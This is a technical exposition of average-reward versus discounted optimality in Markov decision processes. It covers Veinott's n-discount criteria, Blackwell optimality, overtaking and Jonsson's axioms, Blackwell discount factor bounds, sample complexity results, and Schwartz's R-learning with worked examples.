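The first term is the same as before, because (1 + ρ)/ρ = 1/(1 − γ). To find the others, substitute the series into the discounted evaluation equation V = r + γPV. If W stands for the expression in square brackets, this equation becomes (1 + ρ)W = r + PW. Both sides must agree for every power of ρ, which gives

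g = Pg,
g + h = r + Ph,
h + y₁ = Py₁,
y₁ + y₂ = Py₂,

and so on. The second line is Howard's evaluation equation, derived this time from discounting. The third has the same form, with −h in place of the reward and a gain of zero. So y₁ is the bias the policy would have if the reward in each state were −h.

Cao and Zhang (2005), in *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, derive these quantities without using discounting and write y₁ as a weighted sum:

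y₁ = −E[ 1·(R₁ − g) + 2·(R₂ − g) + 3·(R₃ − g) + … ].

The bias weights every step's excess equally. In y₁, a later excess counts more heavily against the policy, so of two policies with equal bias, the one that collects its excess earlier has the higher y₁.

### Veinott's ladder

Veinott turned the series into a sequence of increasingly strict criteria. A policy π* is *n-discount optimal*, for n = −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, if for every starting state s and every other policy π

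lim inf_{γ→1} (1 − γ)⁻ⁿ · [ V^{π*}(s) − V^{π}(s) ] ≥ 0.

The limit inferior, lim inf, is the lowest value that a quantity keeps getting arbitrarily close to as time goes on. It is used because the ordinary limit may not exist for policies that change with time.

With n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1 − γ. For stationary policies, this product approaches the difference in gain as γ approaches 1, so (−1)-discount optimality is the same as having the best average. With n = 0, the formula leaves the difference in value unscaled. If the gains differ, this difference grows without limit in favour of the policy with the higher gain, and if they are equal, it approaches the difference in bias. A 0-discount optimal policy therefore has the highest bias among all policies with the best gain. This is *bias optimality*, which is the same as Blackwell's near optimality. The n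 = 1 criterion compares policies that are still tied on y₁, the n = 2 criterion compares those still tied after that on y₂, and so on. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is n-discount optimal for every n.

Sladký showed that in a problem with r states, two policies that tie on every criterion up to n = r also tie on all later ones. Each of h, y₁, y₂ and so on is a list of r numbers, so at most r of them can be linearly independent, and the later ones are combinations of the earlier ones.

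Gain is compared before bias because a policy with a higher bias can have a lower gain. The toymaker who never advertises or does research has a bias of 5.56 with a popular toy and −4.44 with an unpopular one. Both are higher than under the ambitious policy, but he earns 1 per step on average instead of 2.

In the choice between 10 and 0, the gains are equal and the biases are 9 and −1, so the tie is broken at n = 0. For a tie that lasts longer, compare "1 now, 0 next" with "0 now, 1 next", each followed by zeros forever. Both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1. Their discounted values are 1 and γ, and the difference, 1 − γ, goes to zero. Both choices are therefore nearly optimal in Blackwell's sense. Dividing the difference by 1 − γ gives 1, so the first choice wins at n = 1, and it is the only Blackwell-optimal one. The same pattern continues further up:

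| First choice | Second choice | Difference in discounted value | Bias | y₁ | Settled at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 1 forever | 0, then 1 forever | 10 | 9 and −1 | not needed | n = 0 |
| 1, 0, then zeros | 0, 1, then zeros | 1 − γ | 1 and 1 | −1 and −2 | n = 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, then zeros | 0, 2, 0, then zeros | (1 − γ)² | 2 and 2 | −4 and −4 | n = 2 |

The case n = 1 is useful for training language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 when the model finishes and a wrong one earns nothing. Each further step of reasoning multiplies the value of a correct answer by γ, so for γ near 1 the discounted value is roughly the chance of being correct minus (1 − γ) times the expected number of steps spent on correct answers. Length then matters only when choosing among equally accurate policies. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted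 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality to choose the shortest answers among the most accurate policies. At a smaller γ, a model could get a higher discounted value by giving up some accuracy for shorter answers.

### Finding a bias-optimal policy

Howard's policy iteration can stop before it reaches a bias-optimal policy. In the earlier example with two rooms, A and B, staying in either room earns 2 and walking to the other earns 0. Suppose the method starts with the policy of walking from A to B and then staying there. This policy's gain is 2, the best possible. With h(B) = 0, the evaluation equation gives h(A) = −2. In room A, staying scores 2 + (−2) = 0 and walking scores 0 + 0 = 0. The method keeps the current action in a tie, so it stops, and an agent that starts in A walks to B and earns 2 less than if it had stayed. The first learning algorithms for average reward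 had a similar weakness.

Ties between actions can be broken by comparing them on the next quantity in the series. For the walking policy, y₁(B) = 0, and the third equation gives y₁(A) = 2. From A, staying leads to A and walking leads to B, so the agent should switch to staying. Under the new policy, the bias is 0 in both rooms, and the actions no longer tie because staying scores 2 and walking scores 0. Cao and Zhang prove that such a switch keeps the best average and never lowers the bias. The same procedure works for every later n, using one more term each time.

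This requires exact ties, which are hard to recognise from data. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) studies an agent that has to estimate the rewards from noisy observations. In its example, staying in room 1 earns 2 and staying in room 2 earns 2 + θ, where θ is a small unknown number. Walking from room 2 to room 1 earns 3, and walking back earns 0. If θ is zero or negative, the best policy is to go to room 1 and stay there. If θ is positive, however small, the best policy is to go to room 2 and stay there. For θ = 0.001, this policy has the highest discounted value from both rooms only when γ is above about 0.9995. If θ is exactly zero, the agent cannot rule out a slightly positive θ with any finite amount of data.

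Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats actions as tied if their estimated scores are close enough, and it slowly tightens this tolerance as data come in. The probability that it recommends a wrong policy goes to zero for every n and for Blackwell optimality. But the agent can know at some finite time that its recommendation is probably correct only if exactly one policy satisfies the gain equation and the optimality equation for h. Boone and Tuynman prove that this condition is the same for every n, so it applies equally to learning a policy with the best average and learning a Blackwell-optimal one. Their results apply to communicating problems, in which the agent can always get back to a good state.

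### Comparing running totals

Overtaking optimality also breaks ties, without using a discount factor. A policy is *overtaking optimal* if, from every starting state, its lead in expected total reward over any other policy after T steps has a limit inferior of at least zero as T grows. This criterion is easy to justify because such a policy eventually does at least as well as any other, up to a shortfall that vanishes as T grows. However, an overtaking optimal policy may not exist.

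Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, gives a simple example, based on one by Denardo and Miller. The agent chooses once between the reward streams

u = 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and v = c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …,

where c is a fixed number. The lead of u over v is 2 − c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, and neither choice is overtaking optimal. Economists who study growth have often used a weaker definition, in which a policy is optimal as long as no other policy strictly overtakes it. In this example, that makes both choices optimal, which is no help in choosing between them.

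In 1966 Veinott proposed averaging the lead over time, a criterion called *average overtaking*. In the example, the lead averages 1 − c, so u is better if c is below 1 and v is better if c is above 1, although both have the same gain for every c. Veinott conjectured that finite problems always have a stationary policy that is optimal in this sense, and Denardo and Miller (1968) proved it in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*.

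Lippman showed in 1969 that average overtaking is equivalent to 0-discount optimality in finite problems, so it also selects the bias-optimal policies. Sladký extended the equivalence to n-discount optimality for every n. The criterion for n = −1 divides the total reward after T steps by T. The criterion for n = 0 adds up the running totals for all steps up to T before dividing by T, the one for n = 1 adds up those sums once more before dividing, and so on. If one policy earns "1 now, 0 next" and another earns "0 now, 1 next", the first policy's lead in total reward is 1, 0, 0, 0, …. The running sums of this lead are 1, 1, 1, …, which go to 0 when divided by T. Summing again gives 1, 2, 3, …, T, and dividing by T gives 1. The first policy is therefore better at n = 1 even without discounting, because its reward comes earlier and is included in more of the running totals.

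### Jonsson's axioms

There could be other reasonable ways to break ties, and they might select other policies. Jonsson approached this by listing properties, or axioms, that a ranking of expected reward streams should have. There are five of them:

1. Raising the reward at some step, and lowering it at none, makes a stream strictly better.
2. Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
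3. If cutting both streams off after n steps leaves u strictly better than v for all large n, then u is at least as good as v.
4. Putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking.
5. Adding the same stream to both doesn't change their ranking.

The average reward fails the first axiom, since a change at a single step doesn't affect it. Overtaking and average overtaking satisfy all five. Jonsson proved that if a stationary policy is optimal among stationary policies under any ranking with these properties, it is also average-overtaking optimal among them. Such a ranking may have no optimal policy, as is often the case with overtaking. He left open whether the result holds for policies that change with time.

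A second theorem needs only the first and fifth axioms and the *compensation principle*. Under this principle, delaying a stream by one step and filling the gap with a single payment equal to the stream's long-run average produces a stream exactly as good as the original. In the example above, v is u delayed by one step with a payment of c, and u averages 1, so the two are equally good when c = 1.

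The proof is short when two streams u and v have the same average. Let σ list u's leads over v in total reward after 1, 2, 3, … steps. Then u − v equals σ minus a copy of σ delayed by one step, with 0 as its first entry. By the fifth axiom, u is at least as good as v exactly when σ is at least as good as this delayed copy. By the compensation principle, the first entry that would exactly compensate for the delay is the average of σ. With the first axiom, σ is therefore at least as good as the delayed copy exactly when the average of σ is at least zero, which is the average-overtaking criterion.

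Blackwell optimality is stricter than this, and it violates the second axiom because it ranks "1 now, 0 next" above "0 now, 1 next". Whether this is a problem depends on the reason for not discounting. In Jonsson's main example, the rewards are the welfare of successive generations, and the second axiom means treating all generations equally. Someone who accepts that reason can sensibly stop at bias optimality. In most engineering problems, a preference for earlier rewards that only matters in exact ties is harmless. All these criteria rank streams of *expected* rewards, so they treat a certain reward of 2 as equal to an even chance of 0 or 4. Jonsson notes that the framework therefore can't represent a risk-averse agent.

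### Infinitely many states

Blackwell's proof depends on there being finitely many policies, and his theorem can fail when there are infinitely many. Consider an endless corridor of rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In room n, the agent can either walk to the next room for a reward of 0 or stay permanently for a reward of 1 − 1/n at every step. By walking far enough before it stays, the agent can get an average as close to 1 as it likes, but if it walks forever it gets 0. No policy reaches 1, so none is average-optimal. *Countable state Markovian decision processes under the Doeblin conditions* credits Derman with the general observation that an average-optimal policy may not exist when the number of states is countably infinite.

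With discounting, the post in room n is worth γⁿ⁻¹(1 − 1/n)/(1 − γ) to an agent that starts in room 1. Room n + 1 is better than room n when γ is above 1 − 1/n², so the best room changes at γ = 0.75, 0.889, 0.9375 and so on. Every γ below 1 has a best policy, but the best room keeps changing as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

Even if an optimal policy exists, the criteria can disagree. Flynn (1976), in *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming*, showed that Blackwell's and Veinott's approaches are no longer equivalent with infinitely many states. He also showed that a policy that is optimal under either of them may then not have the best average. To see how, suppose the agent chooses between 0 forever and a stream with 45 steps of +1, 55 of −1, 405 of +1, 495 of −1, 4,050 of +1, 4,950 of −1, and so on, with blocks that keep growing tenfold.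 The stream's total is −10 after 100 steps, −100 after 1,000 and −1,000 after 10,000, so its average reward keeps returning to −0.1. In between, the total is positive most of the time, reaching 395 at step 505. The average of the running totals is therefore positive and growing, and the discounted value is positive for every γ. The stream is better than 0 forever under discounting and average overtaking, but worse under the long-run average, taken as the limit inferior.

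A stationary policy in a finite problem can't produce such a stream, because its expected rewards settle into a cycle of fixed length. With infinitely many states, the state can include a step count, so the blocks can grow forever. Discounting and averaging can also disagree on such streams. Discount weights decline gradually, while an average over T steps cuts off at T, so a swing that discounting smooths out can still push the average below zero. Jonsson notes that an average-overtaking optimal policy is always 0-discount optimal, but a 0-discount optimal policy may not be average-overtaking optimal.

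Flynn gives fairly weak conditions under which policies that are optimal in Blackwell's or Veinott's sense have the best average, and stronger ones under which the two approaches agree. Hordijk and Sladký (1975), in *Sensitive Optimality Criteria in Countable State Dynamic Programming*, require the process to keep returning to one fixed state under every stationary policy, fast enough that the rewards collected between returns have a finite expected total. The series in ρ is then still valid, and n-discount optimality is equivalent to the averaging version for every n, at least for stationary policies. Many inventory and waiting-line problems meet this condition. The corridor doesn't, because an agent that keeps walking never returns.

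The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The lecture notes describe a queue in which one server handles two kinds of customers and can't interrupt a service once it has started. Serving a customer of the first kind brings a higher reward. With a high interest rate, it can be best never to serve the second kind, because a customer of the first kind may arrive while the server is busy and have to wait. The queue of second-kind customers then grows forever, so the system never empties again. Even so, if the server has enough time for everyone, it is Blackwell optimal to serve the first kind whenever one is present and otherwise serve the second.

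A similar difficulty arises when the agent can't observe the state directly. It then has to act on its beliefs, the probabilities it assigns to each state, and even with two states there are infinitely many beliefs. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille showed in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* (2002) that for any margin of error there is a strategy whose value is within that margin of the best for all γ close enough to 1. They also found a problem in which no strategy is exactly Blackwell optimal.

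## Average reward compared with discounted reward

By Blackwell's theorem, a policy that is optimal for discounted reward is also optimal for average reward once γ is close enough to 1. How close γ has to be depends on the problem. Suppose an agent chooses between a single reward of 10, followed by zeros, and a reward of 1 at every step forever. The second option has the higher average reward, 1 against 0, but its discounted value is 1/(1 − γ), which is more than 10 only if γ is above 0.9. If the single reward is 1,000, γ has to be above 0.999.

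*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent in a corridor should walk from position 0 to a goal at position 5. The walk has a discounted cost of 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴, while staying away forever has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ). If γ is below about 0.916, staying away has the lower cost, so the discounted-optimal policy never reaches the goal. Without discounting, the walk has a total cost of 15, while the cost of staying away grows by 1 per step without bound.

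### The Blackwell discount factor

In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* γ_bw as the smallest number such that, for every γ above it, all discount-optimal policies are Blackwell optimal, and therefore also average-optimal. This is stricter than the threshold γ₀ in the usual definition of Blackwell optimality. Above γ₀, a Blackwell-optimal policy is always discount-optimal, but it may tie with a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal.

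For example, one stream has rewards −9, 42, −64, 32, followed by zeros, and another has only zeros. The discounted value of the first stream is (2γ − 1)(4γ − 3)², which is positive for every γ above 1/2 except γ = 3/4, where the two streams tie. So γ₀ is 1/2 and γ_bw is 3/4, and an agent that uses γ = 3/4 could pick the wrong stream.

No single γ is high enough to make the discounted optimum the best long-run policy in every problem. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to move to a state that yields ε at every later step. Moving is better in the long run for any positive ε, but it has the higher discounted return only if γ is above 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.999.

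Any bound on γ_bw must therefore depend on the rewards and probabilities. The one that Grand-Clément and Petrik prove needs no assumptions about recurrent classes. The values of two policies can cross only where a certain polynomial in γ is zero. This polynomial is also zero at γ = 1, and two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be arbitrarily close together. For n states the result is

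γ_bw < 1 − η, with 1/η = 2 · N^(N/2+2) · (L + 1)^N, N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · r_max · m^(2n) · 4^n,

where r_max is the largest absolute reward and m reflects the precision of the data. If m is the common denominator of the probabilities, which is 10 for Howard's toymaker, η is about 2 × 10⁻²². The toymaker's actual threshold is 20/29, or about 0.69. An ordinary 64-bit number can't even distinguish 1 − η from 1. The bound is still useful in theory, because the number of digits in η grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Linear programming with exact arithmetic can therefore find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time.

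In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) get much smaller polynomials by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. They work with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ. For the toymaker, the polynomial is a + bρ, where a and b are integers and |b| ≤ 120. Its positive root is at least 1/120, so γ_bw is at most 120/121, or about 0.992.

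Some thresholds are extremely close to 1, as another example from Allamigeon and colleagues shows. Ten states form a ladder. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a reward of 0 or try to climb for a reward of −3. Each of the nine steps up succeeds with probability 1/10, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. An agent that keeps trying eventually reaches the top, so trying gives the highest average reward. But only about one attempt in a billion succeeds, so trying is discount-optimal only if γ is within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1.

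A γ below the Blackwell threshold γ_bw can be enough to get the best average reward. For example, suppose the choice is between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1.01 one step later, with zeros otherwise. Both choices have an average of 0, so every γ gives a policy with the best average, but γ_bw is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Allamigeon and colleagues study the threshold for average optimality and give the first bound on it for general multichain problems with random transitions. For deterministic problems with n states and whole-number rewards of size at most W, they cite an older result that any γ with 1/(1 − γ) > 8Wn³ is enough. By contrast, Blackwell optimality can require 1/(1 − γ) to grow faster than any power of n, even in deterministic problems.

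### Does γ change the ranking of policies?

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make a more basic objection, which concerns *function approximation*. In large problems an agent can't store a separate action for every state, so it uses a formula with a limited number of parameters, such as a neural network, which can represent only some of the possible policies.

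A policy is discount-optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. When the agent can represent every policy, such a policy always exists. When it can represent only some policies, each may be better than the others in some states and worse in others. Suppose an agent is in room A or room B with equal probability at every step, and can't tell the rooms apart. It must either always go left, which earns 2 in A and 0 in B, or always go right, which earns 0 in A and 3 in B.

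| γ | Left: value in A, in B | Left: mean | Right: value in A, in B | Right: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0 | 1 | 0, 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3, 1 | 2 | 1.5, 4.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 11, 9 | 10 | 13.5, 16.5 | 15 |

For γ below 0.8, left is better in A and right is better in B, so neither is optimal by the definition. Ranking them requires a single number per policy, and the natural candidate is a weighted average of its state values. Naik and colleagues argue for weighting each state s by d(s), the long-run share of time the policy spends there. The means in the table are these weighted averages, and the mean for right is 1.5 times the mean for left at every γ.

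This is true in general. Let J be the sum of d(s)V(s) over all states. The discounted evaluation equation says

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s) V(s′).

Multiply each equation by d(s) and add them up. The rewards add up to the gain g. In the last term, V(s′) gets the weight Σ d(s) p(s′|s), which is the long-run share of time in s′, so this term is γJ. Therefore J = g + γJ, or

J = g/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for all policies, so γ can't change their ranking, and maximising J is the same as maximising the average reward. This holds because an agent whose starting state is drawn from d has the same expected reward, g, at every step. Any other weights on time with a finite sum would give the same ranking. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the identity to a 1994 paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, and note that Sutton and Barto also prove it in their 2018 textbook. On this view, γ is a setting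 to tune in the algorithm rather than part of the problem.

The weakest premise is the choice of weights. Since d depends on the policy, the method weights the states differently for different policies. If the weights are the same for all policies, γ matters again. For example, an agent that always starts in A with γ = 0.5 should go left, because 3 is more than 1.5. A fixed starting state, or a fixed distribution over starting states, gives each policy a single value, so the optimisation problem is well defined even with function approximation.

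Naik and colleagues reject this option because it puts too much weight on the beginning of the agent's life, and in a continuing task the agent may never return to its starting states. This is a good reason to prefer another objective if γ is arbitrary. But it doesn't make the discounted objective ill-defined, so the paper's title overstates its result. If γ represents an interest rate or a chance of being switched off, early rewards do matter more. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that discounted methods that adjust a policy's parameters directly already maximise the value from the starting states. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* also uses a restricted set of policies and ranks them by a single discounted value from the start of the task.

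The argument doesn't apply to tabular problems either, where the agent can choose an action for each state separately. One policy is then best in every state, so no weighting is necessary. That policy can depend on γ, as in a problem that Naik and colleagues describe, where the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 later. Suppose that both choices return it to the start after five steps and that the 2 arrives on the fifth. Choosing the 2 gives the higher average reward, 0.4 per step against 0.2, but it has the higher discounted return only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.84.

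At γ = 0.5, the policy that takes the 1 has a higher value in all nine states than the policy that waits for the 2, but its J is 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the other. Both policies have their highest value in the state just before the 2, but only the one that waits ever goes there. J depends on the rewards each policy receives in the long run, while discounted optimality compares the policies from the same state. Standard discounted algorithms choose the best action in each state by its discounted value, so they don't maximise the average reward for every γ.

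In theory, the conflict disappears once γ is close enough to 1. Naik and colleagues object that, in practice, the required value depends on dynamics the agent doesn't know, and that most algorithms become less stable as γ rises.

### What discounting makes easier

The main mathematical advantage of discounting is *contraction*. If two guesses at the values differ by at most 1 in every state, then after one step of discounted value iteration they differ by at most γ. Repeating the update therefore converges to the unique correct values from any starting guess, and each update multiplies the error by at most γ. This also works on periodic chains, without making them lazy first.

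Contraction also simplifies proofs. The matrix I − γP in the formula for the discounted values is always invertible, but I − P never is. The discounted theory works for every chain structure, including that of the robot on the slope. Many average-reward algorithms assume that the problem is unichain, and Grand-Clément and Petrik note that checking this is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Checking whether a problem is weakly communicating takes only polynomial time.

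Discounted values also change smoothly with the policy, while the gain can jump. Suppose the robot tries to stay at the top of the slope but slips with probability 1/10,000 per step. Its gain falls from 2 to 1, because it will eventually slip. With γ = 0.99, its discounted value only falls from 200 to about 199. The smooth change helps an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, but it also means that the discounted value barely reflects a permanent loss, even for an agent that will run for millions of steps.

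A lower γ also reduces noise, because it gives less weight to distant rewards, which are hard to predict. Dewanto and Gallagher illustrate the trade-off with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. On a grid-navigation task with a threshold of about 0.83, values of γ well above the threshold slowed learning, and values below it led to worse policies. Dewanto and Gallagher also cite Petrik and Scherrer, who showed that a γ below the threshold can still improve performance when rewards are rare, because it reduces estimation error by more than it distorts the objective. As γ approaches 1, the first term in Blackwell's expansion, g/(1 − γ), also becomes much larger than the differences in value between states. Naik addresses this by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward.

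### Solving an average-reward problem through a discounted one

Reductions to a discounted problem use discounting only as a method for maximizing average reward. If a small loss in average reward is acceptable, γ doesn't need to be above the Blackwell discount factor. The size of the loss depends on the *span* of the bias, which is the difference between the highest and lowest bias across states under an optimal policy.

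Suppose the best average g is the same from every state, as in weakly communicating problems, and take a policy that attains it and satisfies the optimality equation with relative values h. Its expected reward in state s is g + h(s) − Σ p(s′|s) h(s′). Add up these rewards over time with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. Most of the h terms cancel, which leaves

V(s) = g/(1 − γ) + h(s) − h̄,

where h̄ is a weighted average of h over the later states. So V(s) is at most one span below g/(1 − γ). The discount-optimal policy has at least this value in every state. By the identity J = g/(1 − γ), its gain is 1 − γ times the long-run average of its values, so

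gain of the discount-optimal policy ≥ g − (1 − γ) · span.

Setting 1 − γ to ε divided by the span is enough to keep the loss to at most ε per step. This reduction relies on the same identity that seemed to make γ irrelevant. In the choice between 1 now and 2 later, the span is 3.2 and the two averages differ by 0.2, so any γ above 0.9375 guarantees the right answer, though the true threshold is 0.84. On the ladder, the span is about 4 billion, which is why γ has to be so close to 1 there.

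The same quantity determines how much data an agent needs when it doesn't know the transition probabilities. The standard theoretical setting gives it a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. In the simplest method, the *plug-in* approach, the agent draws n samples for each of the S · A pairs of state and action, estimates the probabilities, and solves the estimated problem as if it were the true one. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that with discounting, this finds a policy within ε_d of the best discounted value with probability 1 − δ if the total number of samples is of order

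S · A · log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε_d²).

For average reward, a loss of ε per step corresponds to ε_d = ε/(1 − γ). If H is an upper bound on the span, substituting this ε_d and 1 − γ = ε/H into the discounted formula gives S · A · H/ε³, apart from the logarithm, which is the rate that Wang and colleagues reached in 2022. This rate can be improved because the values share the large term g/(1 − γ) and differ between states by an amount of order H, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less than the discounted formula assumes. Zurek and Chen used this in 2024 to replace one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with H, which reduces the rate to S · A · H/ε² up to logarithms.

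Their 2026 paper removes the remaining logarithm of 1/ε. The number of samples is now of order

S · A · H · log(SA/δ) / ε²,

for weakly communicating problems with rewards between 0 and 1. A matching lower bound shows that, apart from a constant factor, no method can do better if it fixes the number of samples per pair in advance. Halving the acceptable loss takes four times as many samples, and so does making the span four times as large. The constant in the proof is huge, about 640,000, and Zurek and Chen made no attempt to reduce it, so the formula is a guide to how the difficulty grows rather than to how many samples a real problem needs.

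The method sets 1/(1 − γ) to the square root of nH/log(8SA/δ). With 10,000 state-action pairs, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, this gives γ of about 0.988 for n = 10,000 and about 0.9988 for n = 1,000,000. More data reduces the noise, so the agent can look further ahead. The formula requires H in advance, although other work has shown that an agent can do without it, with some drawback.

Zurek and Chen also analyse the plug-in approach without discounting, which needs neither γ nor H. In communicating problems, it takes on the order of S · A · D · log(SA/δ)/ε² samples. Here D is the *diameter*, the expected time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. The span is never larger than the diameter and can be much smaller. For example, it is zero if every action earns the same reward, whatever the diameter. The discounted method therefore has the better guarantee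 when the span is known, and the undiscounted one is simpler when it isn't. Both results assume a simulator that can start from any state, whereas an agent in a single continuing run has to reach a state before it can learn about it.

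## The first learning algorithms for average reward

Policy iteration, value iteration and linear programming all need the transition probabilities, which are unknown in many practical problems. A learning agent has to find a good policy by acting and observing what happens. Researchers first developed popular algorithms of this kind for discounted reward, and between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s a small group worked out versions for average reward. Algorithms with convergence proofs, beginning with RVI Q-learning, have since replaced these versions, which are now mainly of historical interest. The newer algorithms still use a table of relative values and a running estimate of the gain.

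### Learning from samples

Each step gives the agent one sample, consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. Dynamic programming averages over all possible next states, but a learning algorithm has only the one that occurred. It therefore moves its estimate a small part of the way towards the value calculated from that sample, so that chance variations roughly cancel over many samples.

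Watkins's *Q-learning*, from 1989, is the standard example. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the discounted total reward after taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. After each step it computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The target minus the current estimate is the *temporal-difference error*, and the algorithm adds a fraction α of this error to Q(s, a). For example, if Q(s, a) is 10, the reward is 6, the best value in the next state is 8 and γ is 0.9, the target is 13.2 and the error is 3.2. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 10.32.

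The action with the highest current value is the *greedy* action. An agent that always takes it may never try a better one, so it usually has to *explore*, for example by choosing at random on 5 percent of its steps. The early experiments showed that exploration causes more trouble for average reward than for discounted reward.

### R-learning

Schwartz adapted Q-learning to average reward in two 1993 papers, *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards* and *Thinking Locally to Act Globally*, and called the result *R-learning*. It keeps a table of relative action values h(s, a) and a single number ĝ, the estimate of the gain. The algorithm works as follows, where h(s) is the highest of the values h(s, a) in state s.

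1. Set all values h(s, a) and the estimate ĝ to zero.
2. In the current state s, take an action a, usually the greedy one, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Update the relative value: h(s, a) ← h(s, a) + α · [ r − ĝ + h(s′) − h(s, a) ].
4. If a now has the highest value in s, update the gain: ĝ ← ĝ + β · [ r + h(s′) − h(s) − ĝ ].
5. Go back to step 2 from state s′.

Step 3 is the Q-learning update without γ and with the estimated gain subtracted from the reward. Step 4 comes from Howard's evaluation equation. Solving that equation for the gain gives g = r(s) + Σ p(s′|s) h(s′) − h(s), and r + h(s′) − h(s) estimates the right-hand side from one sampled transition.

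Howard's toymaker problem illustrates the updates. Suppose that each action always yields its expected reward, and let α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The toymaker starts with a popular toy, and all his estimates are zero.

| Step | State and action | Reward | Next state | Target | New h(s, a) | New ĝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Popular, no advertising | 6 | Unpopular | 6 − 0 + 0 = 6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Unpopular, research | −5 | Popular | −5 − 0.3 + 3 = −2.3 | −1.15 | 0.3 |
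| 3 | Popular, advertising | 4 | Popular | 4 − 0.3 + 3 = 6.7 | 3.35 | 0.67 |

In the first step, not advertising becomes the greedy action for a popular toy, so the gain estimate ĝ moves a tenth of the way from 0 towards 6 + 0 − 3 = 3, reaching 0.3. In the second step, the value of research falls to −1.15, below the untried alternative at 0, so ĝ stays the same. In the third step, the toymaker advertises as an experiment. The value of advertising rises to 3.35, above the 3 for not advertising, so advertising becomes the greedy action and ĝ is updated. The sample is 4 + 3.35 − 3.35 = 4, which gives ĝ = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.67.

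After three steps the estimates are still far off. If we fix the highest value for an unpopular toy at zero, the correct values with a popular toy are 10 for advertising and 9 for not advertising. With an unpopular toy, they are 0 for research and −1 for no research. The correct gain is 2.

These correct values also show why Schwartz updated ĝ only after greedy actions. The sample r + h(s′) − h(s) has an expected value of 4 + 0.8 × 10 − 10 = 2 for advertising and −5 + 0.7 × 10 − 0 = 2 for research, both equal to the gain. For each of the two inferior actions the expected value is 1, which is 1 less than for the best action. If the toymaker took an inferior action on a tenth of his steps and included those samples, ĝ would settle near 1.9. Since the best actions earn 2 per step on average, subtracting only 1.9 would make all relative values increase forever.

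### Advantages over Q-learning

Schwartz called one of Q-learning's problems *ramping*. When rewards are positive on average, discounted values have to rise from zero to about g/(1 − γ), and some rise faster than others for reasons unrelated to which action is better. R-learning subtracts the gain from each reward, so the adjusted rewards average zero and the values don't need to rise this way.

He called the other problem *indifference*. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 every 50 steps, and it wastes one step when it is 40 steps away from the next reward. With γ = 0.9, this lowers its discounted value by only about 0.0015, which is hard to detect in noisy data. In average-reward terms, the wasted step lowers its value by the gain, 1/50 = 0.02, no matter how far away the reward is. The estimate ĝ therefore acts as a penalty on each step. Designers who use Q-learning often add such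 a penalty by hand, for example by giving a reward of −1 for every step that achieves nothing. Schwartz objected that choosing the right number requires knowing how well the best policy does, which the agent is supposed to learn.

He also showed that Q-learning is a special case of R-learning. If the process ends for good with probability 1 − γ after every action, every policy has an average reward of zero, so ĝ drops out. The next state's value counts only with probability γ, so the expected target is the same as in Q-learning.

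All of this assumes that each policy's average reward doesn't depend on the starting state. Schwartz acknowledged that this assumption may fail in practice.

### Schwartz's experiments

Schwartz first tested R-learning and Q-learning on a 50-state problem with distant rewards, adding random noise of +1 or −1 at every step. Both algorithms acted at random on 5 percent of steps, with α = 0.2, β = 0.01 and, for Q-learning, γ = 0.9, and he averaged the results over 50 trials. The best possible average reward with this much exploration was 0.95. Q-learning's values never settled on the optimal policy, which Schwartz attributed to the fixed learning rate, because it lets noise keep disturbing the estimates.

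He then added 100 to every reward, which doesn't change which policy is best. R-learning stalled while ĝ rose from 0 to 101. Starting ĝ at zero caused the delay, and a smaller β would have made it longer. The greedy-only rule worked as intended, because ĝ reached 101, the gain of the best policy without exploration, although the agent could earn only about 100.95 per step while exploring.

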